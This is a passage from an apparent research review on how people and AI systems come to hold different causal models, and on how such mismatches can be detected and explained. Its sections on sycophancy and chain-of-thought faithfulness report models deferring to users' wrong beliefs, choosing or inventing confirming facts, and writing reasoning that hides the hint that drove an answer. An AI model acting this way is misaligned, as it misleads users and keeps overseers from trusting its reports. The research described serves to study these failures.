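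In another conversation, ChatGPT was the one that persisted with a wrong diagnosis. Student C's circuit board worked correctly, and the fault was in the settings of the oscilloscope, the instrument that displays the signal. A probe set to "10x" passes on only a tenth of the voltage, so unless the oscilloscope is set to correct for this, an amplifier that multiplies a signal by ten will appear to leave it unchanged. ChatGPT looked at a photograph and said it was "99%" sure the student had used the wrong pins on the amplifier chip, although the student had used the right ones.

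ChatGPT's error was partly about the state of the world, since it misread the photograph. Wrong pins really could have produced the symptom. But it was also an error about which causes to consider, because a strange reading can come from the board or from the instrument. In the terms used earlier, the reading is a collider:

- Board fault → Reading ← Oscilloscope setting

Finding that the oscilloscope was set wrongly would have removed the reason to suspect a board fault, while inspecting the board more closely could at best have ruled it out as the cause.

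According to Hu and Ash, almost all of the factual errors came after a model had looked at an image. A count of all disagreements between the students and the models would therefore include many that were only about where a wire went. A better photograph or a model with better vision could settle those, but Student A's case is different because ChatGPT had already named the right cause.

The sample is small and self-selected, and students may explore fewer causes under exam pressure. Some also lacked the knowledge to use a correct suggestion. One was close to finding the oscilloscope fault but confused the probe setting with the display's vertical scale control.

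### When different diagnoses lead to the same repair

The most systematic comparison of human and automated diagnoses is *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 204 failed attempts at office and desktop tasks by computer-use agents. These agents, based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5, operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. For each failure, two researchers working separately and an automated debugger each identified the step that caused it, classified the error and proposed a correction.

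The researchers defined the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a new error leading to the failure. In one task, an agent had to draw a line chart but produced a chart of unconnected points. The root cause was at step 21, where the agent believed that the option "Points and Lines" was selected, although the screenshot showed "Points Only".

Before discussing their answers, the two researchers agreed on the exact step 85.8% of the time. The automated debugger matched their final answer much less often. On the 144 failures by the Claude agent, a debugger based on Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the broad category of error in 53.5% of cases, the exact step in 29.2%, and both the step and the detailed type of error in 19.4%. These figures are low even though the researchers could see an automated proposal as they worked, which may have raised their agreement with the debugger as well as with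 each other.

However, these diagnoses can differ without a causal mismatch. In the chart example, another person could blame the agent for not checking the finished chart. That diagnosis names a different step, but both people might expect correcting either step to have the same result. Zhang and colleagues describe some of the debugger's divergent answers as plausible alternative explanations.

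They also had the Claude agent try the 144 failed tasks again. It completed 20 with only a history of its earlier attempt, 41 with an automated diagnosis and 46 with a human one. So the automated diagnoses were nearly as useful as the human ones, though they seldom matched them exactly. Several accounts of a failure may lead to the same successful repair, or the agent may have benefited from the detailed instructions that came with a diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Zhang and colleagues warn that the conditions also differed in where the agent restarted and how it received the diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

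A difference between diagnoses matters more when it changes what needs repair. In one case, the human and automated diagnoses differed on a failure connected with the program that scored the task. If the scoring was at fault, changing the agent's behaviour wouldn't fix the problem.

The categories available to a diagnostician also affect the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the failures four times, each in a different random order, and develop its own classification of errors as it went. Another language model compared the four classifications and found that no two shared a name for any error type, though their meanings partly overlapped. Two diagnosticians might therefore describe similar causal beliefs in quite different words. Only one of the four runs covered all the failures, so the classifications may differ partly because they were based on different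 cases.

The people and the debugger worked in parallel, so the experiment can't show how either would have responded to the other's objections. Its agents and debuggers are also several model generations old.

### Common ground and the work of repair

Many of the failures in these studies began with a misunderstanding. A model lacked information about a symptom or a requirement, and a person didn't know what the model had assumed. In conversation research, common ground means the beliefs, assumptions, goals and awareness of the situation that people share and rely on when they act together. People build it by checking that they have understood each other and by repair, which means correcting misunderstandings as they notice them.

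Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, apply these ideas to language models, drawing on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies. They distinguish three ways of working by how much common ground the interaction supports and who does the repair:

- One-shot assistance: the person asks for something, the system supplies it, and the person corrects any mistakes.
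- Weak collaboration: the two go back and forth, but the person has to notice each misunderstanding, work out what the system assumed and steer it back.
- Grounded collaboration: the system helps by stating its assumptions, keeping track of the context and making misunderstandings visible.

A long exchange can therefore look like teamwork while the person does nearly all of the repair. In the SQL study, ChatGPT's answers to one participant rested on guesses about the schema, or how the tables were organised. The participant had to notice this themselves. Partway through, they realised that ChatGPT "has no idea what the schema looks like" and changed how they wrote prompts.

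The practitioners increased common ground partly by asking the system to restate its assumptions and partly by dividing the work into smaller, narrower stages. Restating assumptions should help to expose a causal mismatch, provided that the stated assumptions are the ones that actually produced the recommendation. Dividing the work could hide a mismatch, however, because if the person at the subscription company asks the system only to compare courier prices, they need very little common ground, and nothing in that task calls for the system to mention gifts.

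Repairing a misunderstanding also doesn't settle a disagreement, since the person may fully understand that the system's explanation is lapsing gifts and still want faster couriers. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a framework based on practitioners' accounts. They didn't measure how long people spent on repair, or how many of the breakdowns involved beliefs about causes.

### What happens after a failed fix

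A failed repair can leave the person and the system recommending different things, even if both reason correctly. This can happen even though the failure is evidence about the cause, which ought to help them agree.

Suppose the subscription company pays for faster couriers and misses its target for cancellations. In the earlier calculation, the person gave the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the system gave it 0.3. Faster couriers had a 0.3 chance of failing if delays were the cause and a 0.8 chance if the season was. The failure therefore multiplies both parties' odds for the delay hypothesis by 3/8:

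- The person: 4 to 1 becomes 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.60
- The system: 3 to 7 becomes 9 to 56, or a probability of 0.14

If another courier firm would have the same chance of success as the first, the person should still prefer to try one, because they would expect it to succeed with probability 0.50, compared with 0.40 for renewal offers. Judged by the system's causal model, this second attempt would look stubborn. If it also failed, the person's probability for the delay hypothesis would fall to 0.36 and their recommendation would change.

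People can also explain a failure away. The person might decide that new couriers always start badly, so the attempt had a 0.6 chance of failing even if delays were the cause. Each failure would then reduce the odds on delays by only a quarter, and it would take five failures for the person to think the season was the more likely cause. The excuse may be reasonable, but if the person thinks of it only after the failure, it protects their causal model from the evidence.

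In the system's model, the company has treated only a symptom, so the failure is expected. The person can point to punctual boxes as proof that the fix is working and that cancellations need more time to fall.

Student C's conversation contains part of this pattern. After ChatGPT blamed the wrong pins, the student supplied a second photograph that could have corrected the mistake. ChatGPT misread it in the same way as the first, replied that it "confirms exactly what the problem is" and made three more false claims about the board.

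The SQL study offers weaker evidence. In eight attempts, participants settled into a loop of fixing and verifying without going back to the original materials. This is efficient if they have understood the problem, but otherwise each failed version may lead them to adjust the repair when they should be reconsidering the fault. Sullivan and colleagues don't report in how many of the eight attempts participants had misunderstood the problem.

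In the agent study, asking the Claude agent to diagnose its own earlier attempt before continuing helped very little. It completed 22 of the 144 tasks, compared with 20 when it had only the history. An agent that misread the screen the first time may misread it again when it looks for its mistake.

The study's classification includes a category for agents that attribute a failure to the wrong cause and so choose the wrong repair, but the researchers never used it. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because the researchers labelled only the earliest error in each attempt, and an agent can't misdiagnose a failure until something has gone wrong.

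Even with a correct diagnosis, an agent may still fail the task. With the human diagnoses, the agent fixed the original error in 75 of the 144 attempts but completed only 46 tasks, so in at least 29 attempts it fixed that error and still failed. Someone who saw only the final result might wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was mistaken.

When a fix fails, the person often has to work out what the system was assuming before they can decide what the failure means. The subscription company's system might propose renewal offers, then a discount in the eleventh month, then a reminder to people who bought gifts. All three make sense if gift subscriptions are lapsing, but if the system doesn't state this assumption, the person has to infer it. A report of what the system had tried and why, like a handover note, would save some of that effort. Without one, the person may treat the three failures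 as unrelated and miss that all the proposals depended on the same causal belief.

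## Detecting a mismatch, including one hidden by agreement

A failed repair gives the person and the system a reason to compare their assumptions. Agreement gives them no such reason, even when it means little. They may agree by coincidence, as they did about the December voucher, or because one deferred to the other. The system may drop its theory about gifts because the person sounds sure about couriers, or the person may accept the gift theory because the system explains it fluently.

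A log of recommendations would look the same in all these cases. To find the mismatch, someone has to learn what each party would expect if something changed, and what actually led the system to its answer.

### When the system adopts the person's explanation

Language models often defer to a user's view, even when it is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of this. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions; in 14.7% of cases, the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues found that a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average, and at least 46.6% of the time in each of seven model families. Newer models may behave differently.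 Both studies also used questions with known answers, whereas nobody can look up why the company's customers leave.

A system can also reinforce a belief without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit it. Suppose the person gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that delays cause the cancellations, and the system quotes one customer comment, about either couriers or gifts. If delays are the cause, 80% of comments are about couriers, compared with 20% if the season is. By Bayes's rule, a comment about couriers raises the person's probability to 0.94, and one about gifts lowers it to 0.50.

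If the season is the true cause and the system picks a comment at random, the person's probability falls to 0.59 on average. Now suppose the system instead picks a comment as if the hypothesis the person has just named were true. In Batista and Griffiths's model, people name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so this person names delays 80% of the time. The average then stays at exactly 0.80, whatever the truth is:

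E[P(h | new example)] = P(h)

The examples come from the person's own expectations, so on average they can't correct those expectations. Individuals do change, however, and someone who keeps naming couriers keeps reading about them and grows more certain. If the person always named the more likely hypothesis, even the average would rise to 0.85 after one comment.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 1960 number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely they were to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but 2-8-14 would show the guess was wrong.

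With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot presented random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The default results were close to those of a chatbot instructed to confirm each guess (8.4% and a rise of 9.5 points). When the chatbot was instructed to contradict each guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly better than with the confirming chatbot. Because the game concerns a rule about numbers, it measures something close to a causal belief, not a causal belief itself.

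A careful person might hope to notice such one-sidedness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who makes no reasoning errors and starts undecided between two hypotheses. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two facts, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion just stated, inventing it if necessary.

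The user became 99% sure of the false hypothesis in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, but almost never with an impartial one. Even when only one response in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they restricted the chatbot to true facts. It could still choose which ones to present, and when the user's opinion is false, at least one of two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. False certainty became rarer but still increased with sycophancy. Second, they told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This helped most when the chatbot often invented facts, because the user could spot the pattern. Selected truths were harder to detect. Even with both remedies, false certainty was more common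 than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the responses were sycophantic.

The simulation shows that careful reasoning isn't a complete defence, although it can't measure how many real people go wrong. The company's system could make the person certain about couriers by quoting only genuine complaints.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes an extreme case of this. In its logs, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised the user's own thoughts back to them, and 37.5% told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. The chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when it came up. Ordinary office conversations are presumably much milder.

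Jain and Khurana propose a stress test in which researchers check whether the assistant keeps a justified belief after an expert states a mistaken opinion. The person at the company could run a simple version by asking why customers cancel in three fresh conversations, blaming couriers in one, blaming gifts in another and offering no theory in the third. If the system agrees with both theories, neither agreement is much evidence that the theory is right. But a small shift toward the person's view can be reasonable, since the person may have read complaints that the system hasn't.

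### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

If the system writes out its reasoning before it answers, the person could simply read it and look for couriers or gifts. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would affect the conclusion.
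- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the written steps, not from something else.
- Completeness: the steps include every factor that mattered critically.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

In the usual test, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as "the answer is C", and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment they describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, but wrote the calculation as if it had worked forwards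 from 0.8 to 4.

At the subscription company, the person's remark about couriers could act as the hint. The system might then recommend faster couriers because of that remark, but write an argument that appears to reach the recommendation from delivery records.

Some researchers think hint tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the remark about couriers might lead the system to examine delivery records, which then decide the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful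 than others, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to naturally worded questions without planted hints. Reasoning models did better but still produced some. So if the system's reasoning mentions gifts, the person has learned of a theory worth discussing, but if it mentions only couriers, the person can't conclude that the system has no other theory, or that couriers had anything to do with the answer.

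A more direct check is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated pipeline that does this for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the two inputs to a and b, the model made the mistake in only one of 30, suggesting that the misleading names had caused it.

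Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the results of such edits. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit and had to judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools made the agent more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, it did so in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

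The person at the company could collect 30 answers with the sentence about couriers and 30 without it, and compare how often the system recommends faster delivery. This would show whether the sentence influenced the recommendation, but not what effect the system predicts faster delivery would have. To find that out, the person would have to ask it about the task itself.

### Counting the arrows that differ

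If both parties can draw their causal models, the simplest measure of the mismatch is structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one diagram into the other. Both diagrams have Season → Delay, but only the person's has Delay → Cancellation and only the system's has Season → Cancellation, so the distance is 2.

Jain and Khurana suggest this measure for comparing an expert's model with an assistant's. They also suggest graph edit distance, which counts added and removed variables as well. Graph edit distance would be useful if the system had included lapsing gifts in its diagram and the person hadn't thought of them.

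Neither count measures how a difference affects the decision. Suppose the diagrams also include warehouse overtime and help-desk calls, and a colleague copies the person's diagram but adds two arrows, Season → Overtime and Season → Calls. The distance between the colleague's diagram and the person's is also 2, but neither overtime nor calls leads to cancellations in either diagram. So the colleague and the person expect the same effects from couriers and renewal offers, and make the same choice.

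A smaller distance can reflect a more important disagreement. If another colleague draws the person's diagram with the arrow between delay and cancellation reversed, the distance is 1 (or 2 in versions that count a reversal as a removal and an addition), but that colleague expects faster couriers to prevent no cancellations. The distance is 0 between two people who disagree only about how strong an effect is.

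### Comparing predictions about actions

A better comparison asks each party what would happen to the cancellation rate if someone acted. Their models give these answers:

| Intervention | The person | The system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| Every box arrives on time | 4% | 6% |
| Every box arrives late | 12% | 6% |
| Renewal offers stop gifts from lapsing | 6% | 3% |

The last figure for the system is 3% because holiday customers would then cancel only as often as everyone else.

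The first row, a forecast without any intervention, shows no disagreement. The predictions differ by two percentage points in the second row, do(no delay), and by six when every box is made late. Nobody would make every box late on purpose, but asking about it is harmless, and a courier strike could come close to causing it. Questions about bad or unlikely actions can therefore reveal more than questions about the plans under discussion.

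This method also exposes false agreement. For the December voucher, it would be enough to ask how much the voucher would help if couriers were never late.

The person and the system don't always need to resolve a difference in their predictions. With 20,000 customers, the two percentage points for punctual delivery amount to 400 cancellations. If couriers are worth their price only when they prevent at least 1,000 cancellations, both the person and the system should reject them.

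The main difficulty is getting independent answers. The person should write down their predictions before seeing the system's, and should ask the system in a conversation that doesn't mention their theory. Rewording the question a few times also helps check that the system's figure is stable. Even then, the comparison shows only that the parties disagree, not who is right.

### What existing records can show

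The company may be able to find out who is right without trying anything new. Each diagram implies that two variables are independent once a third is known:

- The person: season and cancellation are independent given delay.
- The system: delay and cancellation are independent given season.

So the person's model predicts that customers with late boxes cancel at the same rate in December as in June, while the system's predicts that late and punctual customers cancel at the same rate within a season. The company needs records that show the season, the delay and the outcome for each customer. For 20,000 customers, the two models predict these numbers of cancellations:

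| Group | Customers | The person | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday season, late | 4,500 | 540 | 585 |
| Holiday season, on time | 1,500 | 60 | 195 |
| Rest of the year, late | 500 | 60 | 15 |
| Rest of the year, on time | 13,500 | 540 | 405 |

Both columns add up to 1,200, so the company couldn't distinguish the models from its totals. The predictions are furthest apart, relative to their size, for the 2,000 customers who had punctual boxes in the holiday season or late ones outside it. If every holiday box had been late and every other box punctual, nobody could distinguish the models, even with unlimited records of this kind.

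The records might also contradict both diagrams. If, within each season, customers whose boxes came late cancelled more than those whose boxes came on time, and holiday customers cancelled more than others whether or not their boxes were late, both causes would probably be operating. But a hidden cause could produce part of this pattern. Remote customers, for example, might get late boxes and also cancel more often because the contents don't suit them. Late delivery and cancellation would then be correlated within a season even if neither caused the other. An independence test can provide evidence against a diagram, but passing it doesn't prove the diagram correct.

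Some disagreements don't show up in the records. If the company had never recorded the season, "late boxes make customers cancel" and "customers who are leaving get late boxes" would fit any table of delays and cancellations equally well.

The same test can show whether a diagram matches what the person believes. Dettki and colleagues found that people often treat variables as related when the diagram in front of them makes them independent. Someone who draws Season → Delay → Cancellation may still expect more cancellations in December than in June among customers whose boxes arrive on time. That answer contradicts the diagram and suggests that the person already has some suspicion that the season also affects cancellations in another way.

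### Whether one party can predict the other's answers

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well one party can predict what the other would say or do if the case were changed. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to explanations that language models generate in ordinary language. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers "no", the explanation has failed, even though the answer is correct.

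Chen and colleagues give each explanation two scores. Precision is the share of changed cases in which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer, leaving out cases where the explanation implies no answer. Generality is higher when the explanation lets the reader make predictions about more varied cases. An explanation can score high on one and low on the other.

In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. On such yes-or-no questions, readers who used GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers were right 81–84% of the time. To check the method, the researchers also made models justify answers they hadn't chosen, and the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

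People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with precision (0.012), even though they agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a reason not to accept the system's account of gifts just because it is well written.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand a model, but this small study is better evidence that explanations make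 people feel they understand it.

When language models replaced human readers, explanations improved the models' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, far more than they helped people. These simulated readers matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. Researchers use them because studies with people are hard to scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict without using the explanation. A simulated reader's high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person would do as well.

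These experiments all measured people's mental models of an AI system, not of a shared task. Someone who correctly predicts that the system will identify gifts as the cause may still disagree with it, but knowing where they disagree is better than wrongly believing they agree. Jain and Khurana would apply the test in both directions and include questions about future interventions, which would bring it closer to measuring the causal models themselves.

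### When a short diagram and a long one agree

Some apparent mismatches are only differences in detail. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a coarse causal model agrees with a finer one. It requires a translation from the detailed model's variables and interventions to those of the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

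The system's diagram has a short version, Season → Cancellation, and a long version, Season → Gift lapse → Cancellation. Suppose the gift subscriptions of 20% of customers run out in the holiday season, and none run out at other times. Of those customers, 53% cancel, compared with 3% of everyone else. The holiday cancellation rate is 0.2 × 53% + 0.8 × 3% = 13%, and the rate for the rest of the year is 3%. The short version has the same two rates, and the translation into it just leaves out gifts. Both versions also predict that punctual delivery would leave the overall rate at 6%. They make the same prediction for every intervention that the short version can express, but the short version can't express renewal offers.

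The condition fails when one coarse description covers detailed interventions with different effects. Suppose half of the late boxes come with a text message warning the customer. Customers who get a warning cancel at a rate of 4%, the same as those whose boxes arrive on time, while those who don't get one cancel at a rate of 20%. The overall cancellation rate for customers with late boxes is still 12%.

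Someone might ask what would happen if the company halved the number of late boxes. Cancellations would fall to 4% if the unannounced delays disappeared, but stay at 6% if the announced ones did. The person and the system could share this detailed model and still answer 4% and 6% because they imagined removing different delays. This would look like their original disagreement, but asking which delays each had in mind would resolve it.

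Barez and colleagues use causal abstraction to define faithful reasoning. Under their definition, a system's written reasoning can leave out most of what happens inside the network, but it must be right about what would change the answer. If the reasoning presents delivery records as decisive for a recommendation, for example, changing those records should change the recommendation.

### What each measure costs and misses

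Reading the system's reasoning takes a few minutes. Editing prompts requires repeated runs. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1–2. Studies with people cost more, because Chen and colleagues needed a qualifying exam and three people to judge each changed case. For the subscription company, the cheapest useful steps are probably to write down a few predictions about actions and then split its records by season.

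| Measure | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Only the system's answer | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
| Prompt edits | Many answers to each version of the prompt | What the system expects an action to do |
| Structural Hamming distance | Two diagrams with the same variables | Strengths, and effects on the decision |
| Predictions under do() | Separate numerical answers from each party | Actions nobody asks about, and who is right |
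| Independence test | Detailed records with enough exceptions | Hidden causes and unrecorded variables |
| Counterfactual simulatability | Explanations, changed cases and readers | Whether the reader agrees with the system |
| Causal abstraction | A detailed model and a translation | Actions that the coarse model can't express |

A company could also count how often people override the system, which Jain and Khurana list among the possible signs of poor alignment. Most companies could collect this number easily, but it would miss false agreement, because people would never override a system that always adopted their explanation.

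## Explaining the system's model to the person

Once the subscription company has found the mismatch, the system could describe its whole model to explain why it recommends renewal offers, but most of that would be irrelevant or already familiar. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, have proposed explaining only the differences between the system's model and the person's that affect the plan.

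### The smallest change that makes a plan look right

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced this method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected that earlier planning systems justified plans only in terms of their own models, which doesn't help a person with a different model.

In their setting, the system has a model M^R (R for robot) and the person has a model M^H. Each contains the facts that are true at the start, the goal, and the available actions. An action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen) and effects. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works. The system's plan π* needs explaining when it is optimal in the system's model but not in the person's:

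C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R), but C(π*, M^H) > C*(M^H)

A search then looks for the explanation:

1. Start from the person's model.
2. Make one change that brings it closer to the system's model, by adding something that only the system's model contains or removing something that only the person's contains.
3. Find the cheapest plan in the changed model. If the system's plan is equally cheap, the change is the explanation.
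4. If no single change is enough, try pairs of changes, then larger sets.

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It has to carry a block from one place to another, and it may topple over if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. In its model, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and the "tuck" action achieves both. Its plan is therefore to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person's model has no such preconditions for moving, so tucking looks like a wasted step. The person also doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. The two models therefore differ in three places, and the search tries each difference on its own:

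| Change to the person's model | Cheapest plan in the changed model |
|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down |

Only the last change makes the robot's plan optimal, so the explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

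The full search assumes that the system has a copy of the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own, and that the person is as good as the planner at finding an optimal plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested how fast the search ran and how short its explanations were, but not whether anyone understood them. In place of real people's models, they used copies of the planner's model with preconditions and effects deleted at random.

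When the two models differed in ten places, one to three changes were enough in two of the three test domains. The search slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

### What a short explanation leaves out

An explanation like the one for Fetch can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. If they find out that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, because they still don't know that tucking does both, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation, which keeps the plan optimal whatever else the person learns about the system's model. For Fetch, the person must learn that tucking lowers the torso, along with either of the missing preconditions.

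Either precondition is enough, so the system has to choose between two explanations of the same length. The search ranks them equally, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value theoretically equivalent changes differently.

Even a monotonic explanation can leave a causal mismatch in place. Suppose faster couriers and renewal offers cost the same, so the better plan is the one with the lower predicted cancellation rate. The person predicts 4% with faster couriers and 6% with renewal offers. The system explains that gift subscriptions are lapsing and that offers would lower the rate to 3%. If the person accepts this and changes nothing else, they will now prefer the offers, but they will still believe that delay causes cancellations. The system's model has no arrow from delay to cancellation. The explanation is monotonic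 because learning about this remaining difference would only make couriers look worse.

But the person still believes that late boxes drive customers away, so the agreement may not outlast this decision, as with the December voucher.

An explanation may change the person's estimate of the system's model, or it may change what the person believes about the task itself. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, describes the person's model as their estimate of the robot's model. The distinction hardly matters with Fetch. The robot's designers know how its joints work, so a person who learns what the robot's model contains has good reason to believe it. The person at the company has no such assurance about gifts.

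### Choosing a plan the person already expects

A system can avoid explaining itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that already makes sense in the person's model, M^H. Such a plan must be close to optimal in M^H and still reach the goal in the system's own model, M^R, so the system may have to give up the plan that is optimal in M^R.

Following the plan the person expects works when the difference is one of taste or efficiency. A robot could take the expected corridor even if another is slightly shorter. But the Fetch robot can't follow the expected plan, because it can't safely move without tucking its arm. The company has the same problem, because the person expects the system to recommend faster couriers, which achieve nothing in the system's model. Unlike a sycophantic system, an explicable planner couldn't recommend them anyway, because its plan has to work in its own model.

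The person can also prompt an explanation by asking why the system didn't do something else. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats this question as a new constraint on the planning problem, such as "the plan must include faster couriers". Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses a similar approach for systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities. The planner builds a hypothetical model that incorporates the person's question, plans again and compares the new plan with the original. If no plan exists, Sarwar uses a version of model reconciliation to show the person what makes the problem unsolvable.

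At the company, the system would report that a plan with couriers alone leaves cancellations at 6%. That answers the question, but the figure comes from the causal model that the person disputes. Asking for a comparison is most useful when the person accepts the system's causal model but has overlooked one of its consequences.

### Letting a language model guess the difference

People don't write out their beliefs in a planning language before asking for help. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to predict, from the person's question, only the relevant difference between the person's model and the robot's. Someone who asks "Why can you not grasp the apple?" presumably believes that the robot can see the apple and knows how to grasp it.

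Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It has a database of known objects, a list of the objects it currently detects, and a record of which actions are available or blocked. The language model picks out the object and the action in the question and searches these records in order:

- If the object isn't in the database, the robot explains that it doesn't know the object.
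- If the action is available after all, the robot says so.
- If the robot hasn't detected the object in the current scene, it explains that.
- If a precondition blocks the action, the robot names the precondition. Otherwise, it explains that nobody has trained it to do the action.

The person can then object. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the person can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. Chakraborti and colleagues had allowed for such negotiation but hadn't built it.

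Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 episodes in a simulation of the robot, running each three times. The explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to detect an object and in 79% of those where a precondition was missing. The robot's suggestions for how to recover, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78% of the time. These scores average the judgements of one researcher and the language model itself, which agreed closely. The same model did considerably worse when it had only the camera image, without the robot's records.

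Some of the mistakes came from misread names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. With a short dictionary of such terms, the model's accuracy on missing preconditions rose from 79% to 92%.

An explanation counted as accurate if it matched one prepared in advance. Besch and colleagues didn't study whether users found the explanations helpful, which they name as a next step. Most of the differences in their tests were about the state of the world, such as whether a mug was on the table. Even when a precondition was missing, the person and the robot could agree that pouring requires holding the thermos and disagree only about whether the robot was holding it. The study therefore measured something close to, but not quite, a causal mismatch.

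The robot's beliefs are stored in records that the language model can search, which is an advantage over a general-purpose assistant. The subscription company's system has no such list of causes. If it explains a recommendation by saying that gifts are lapsing, nobody can look up whether that belief produced the recommendation. The system's written reasoning may not show this either, because language models, as we have seen, often leave out of their reasoning what led to their answers.

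### Handing over a task without modelling the recipient

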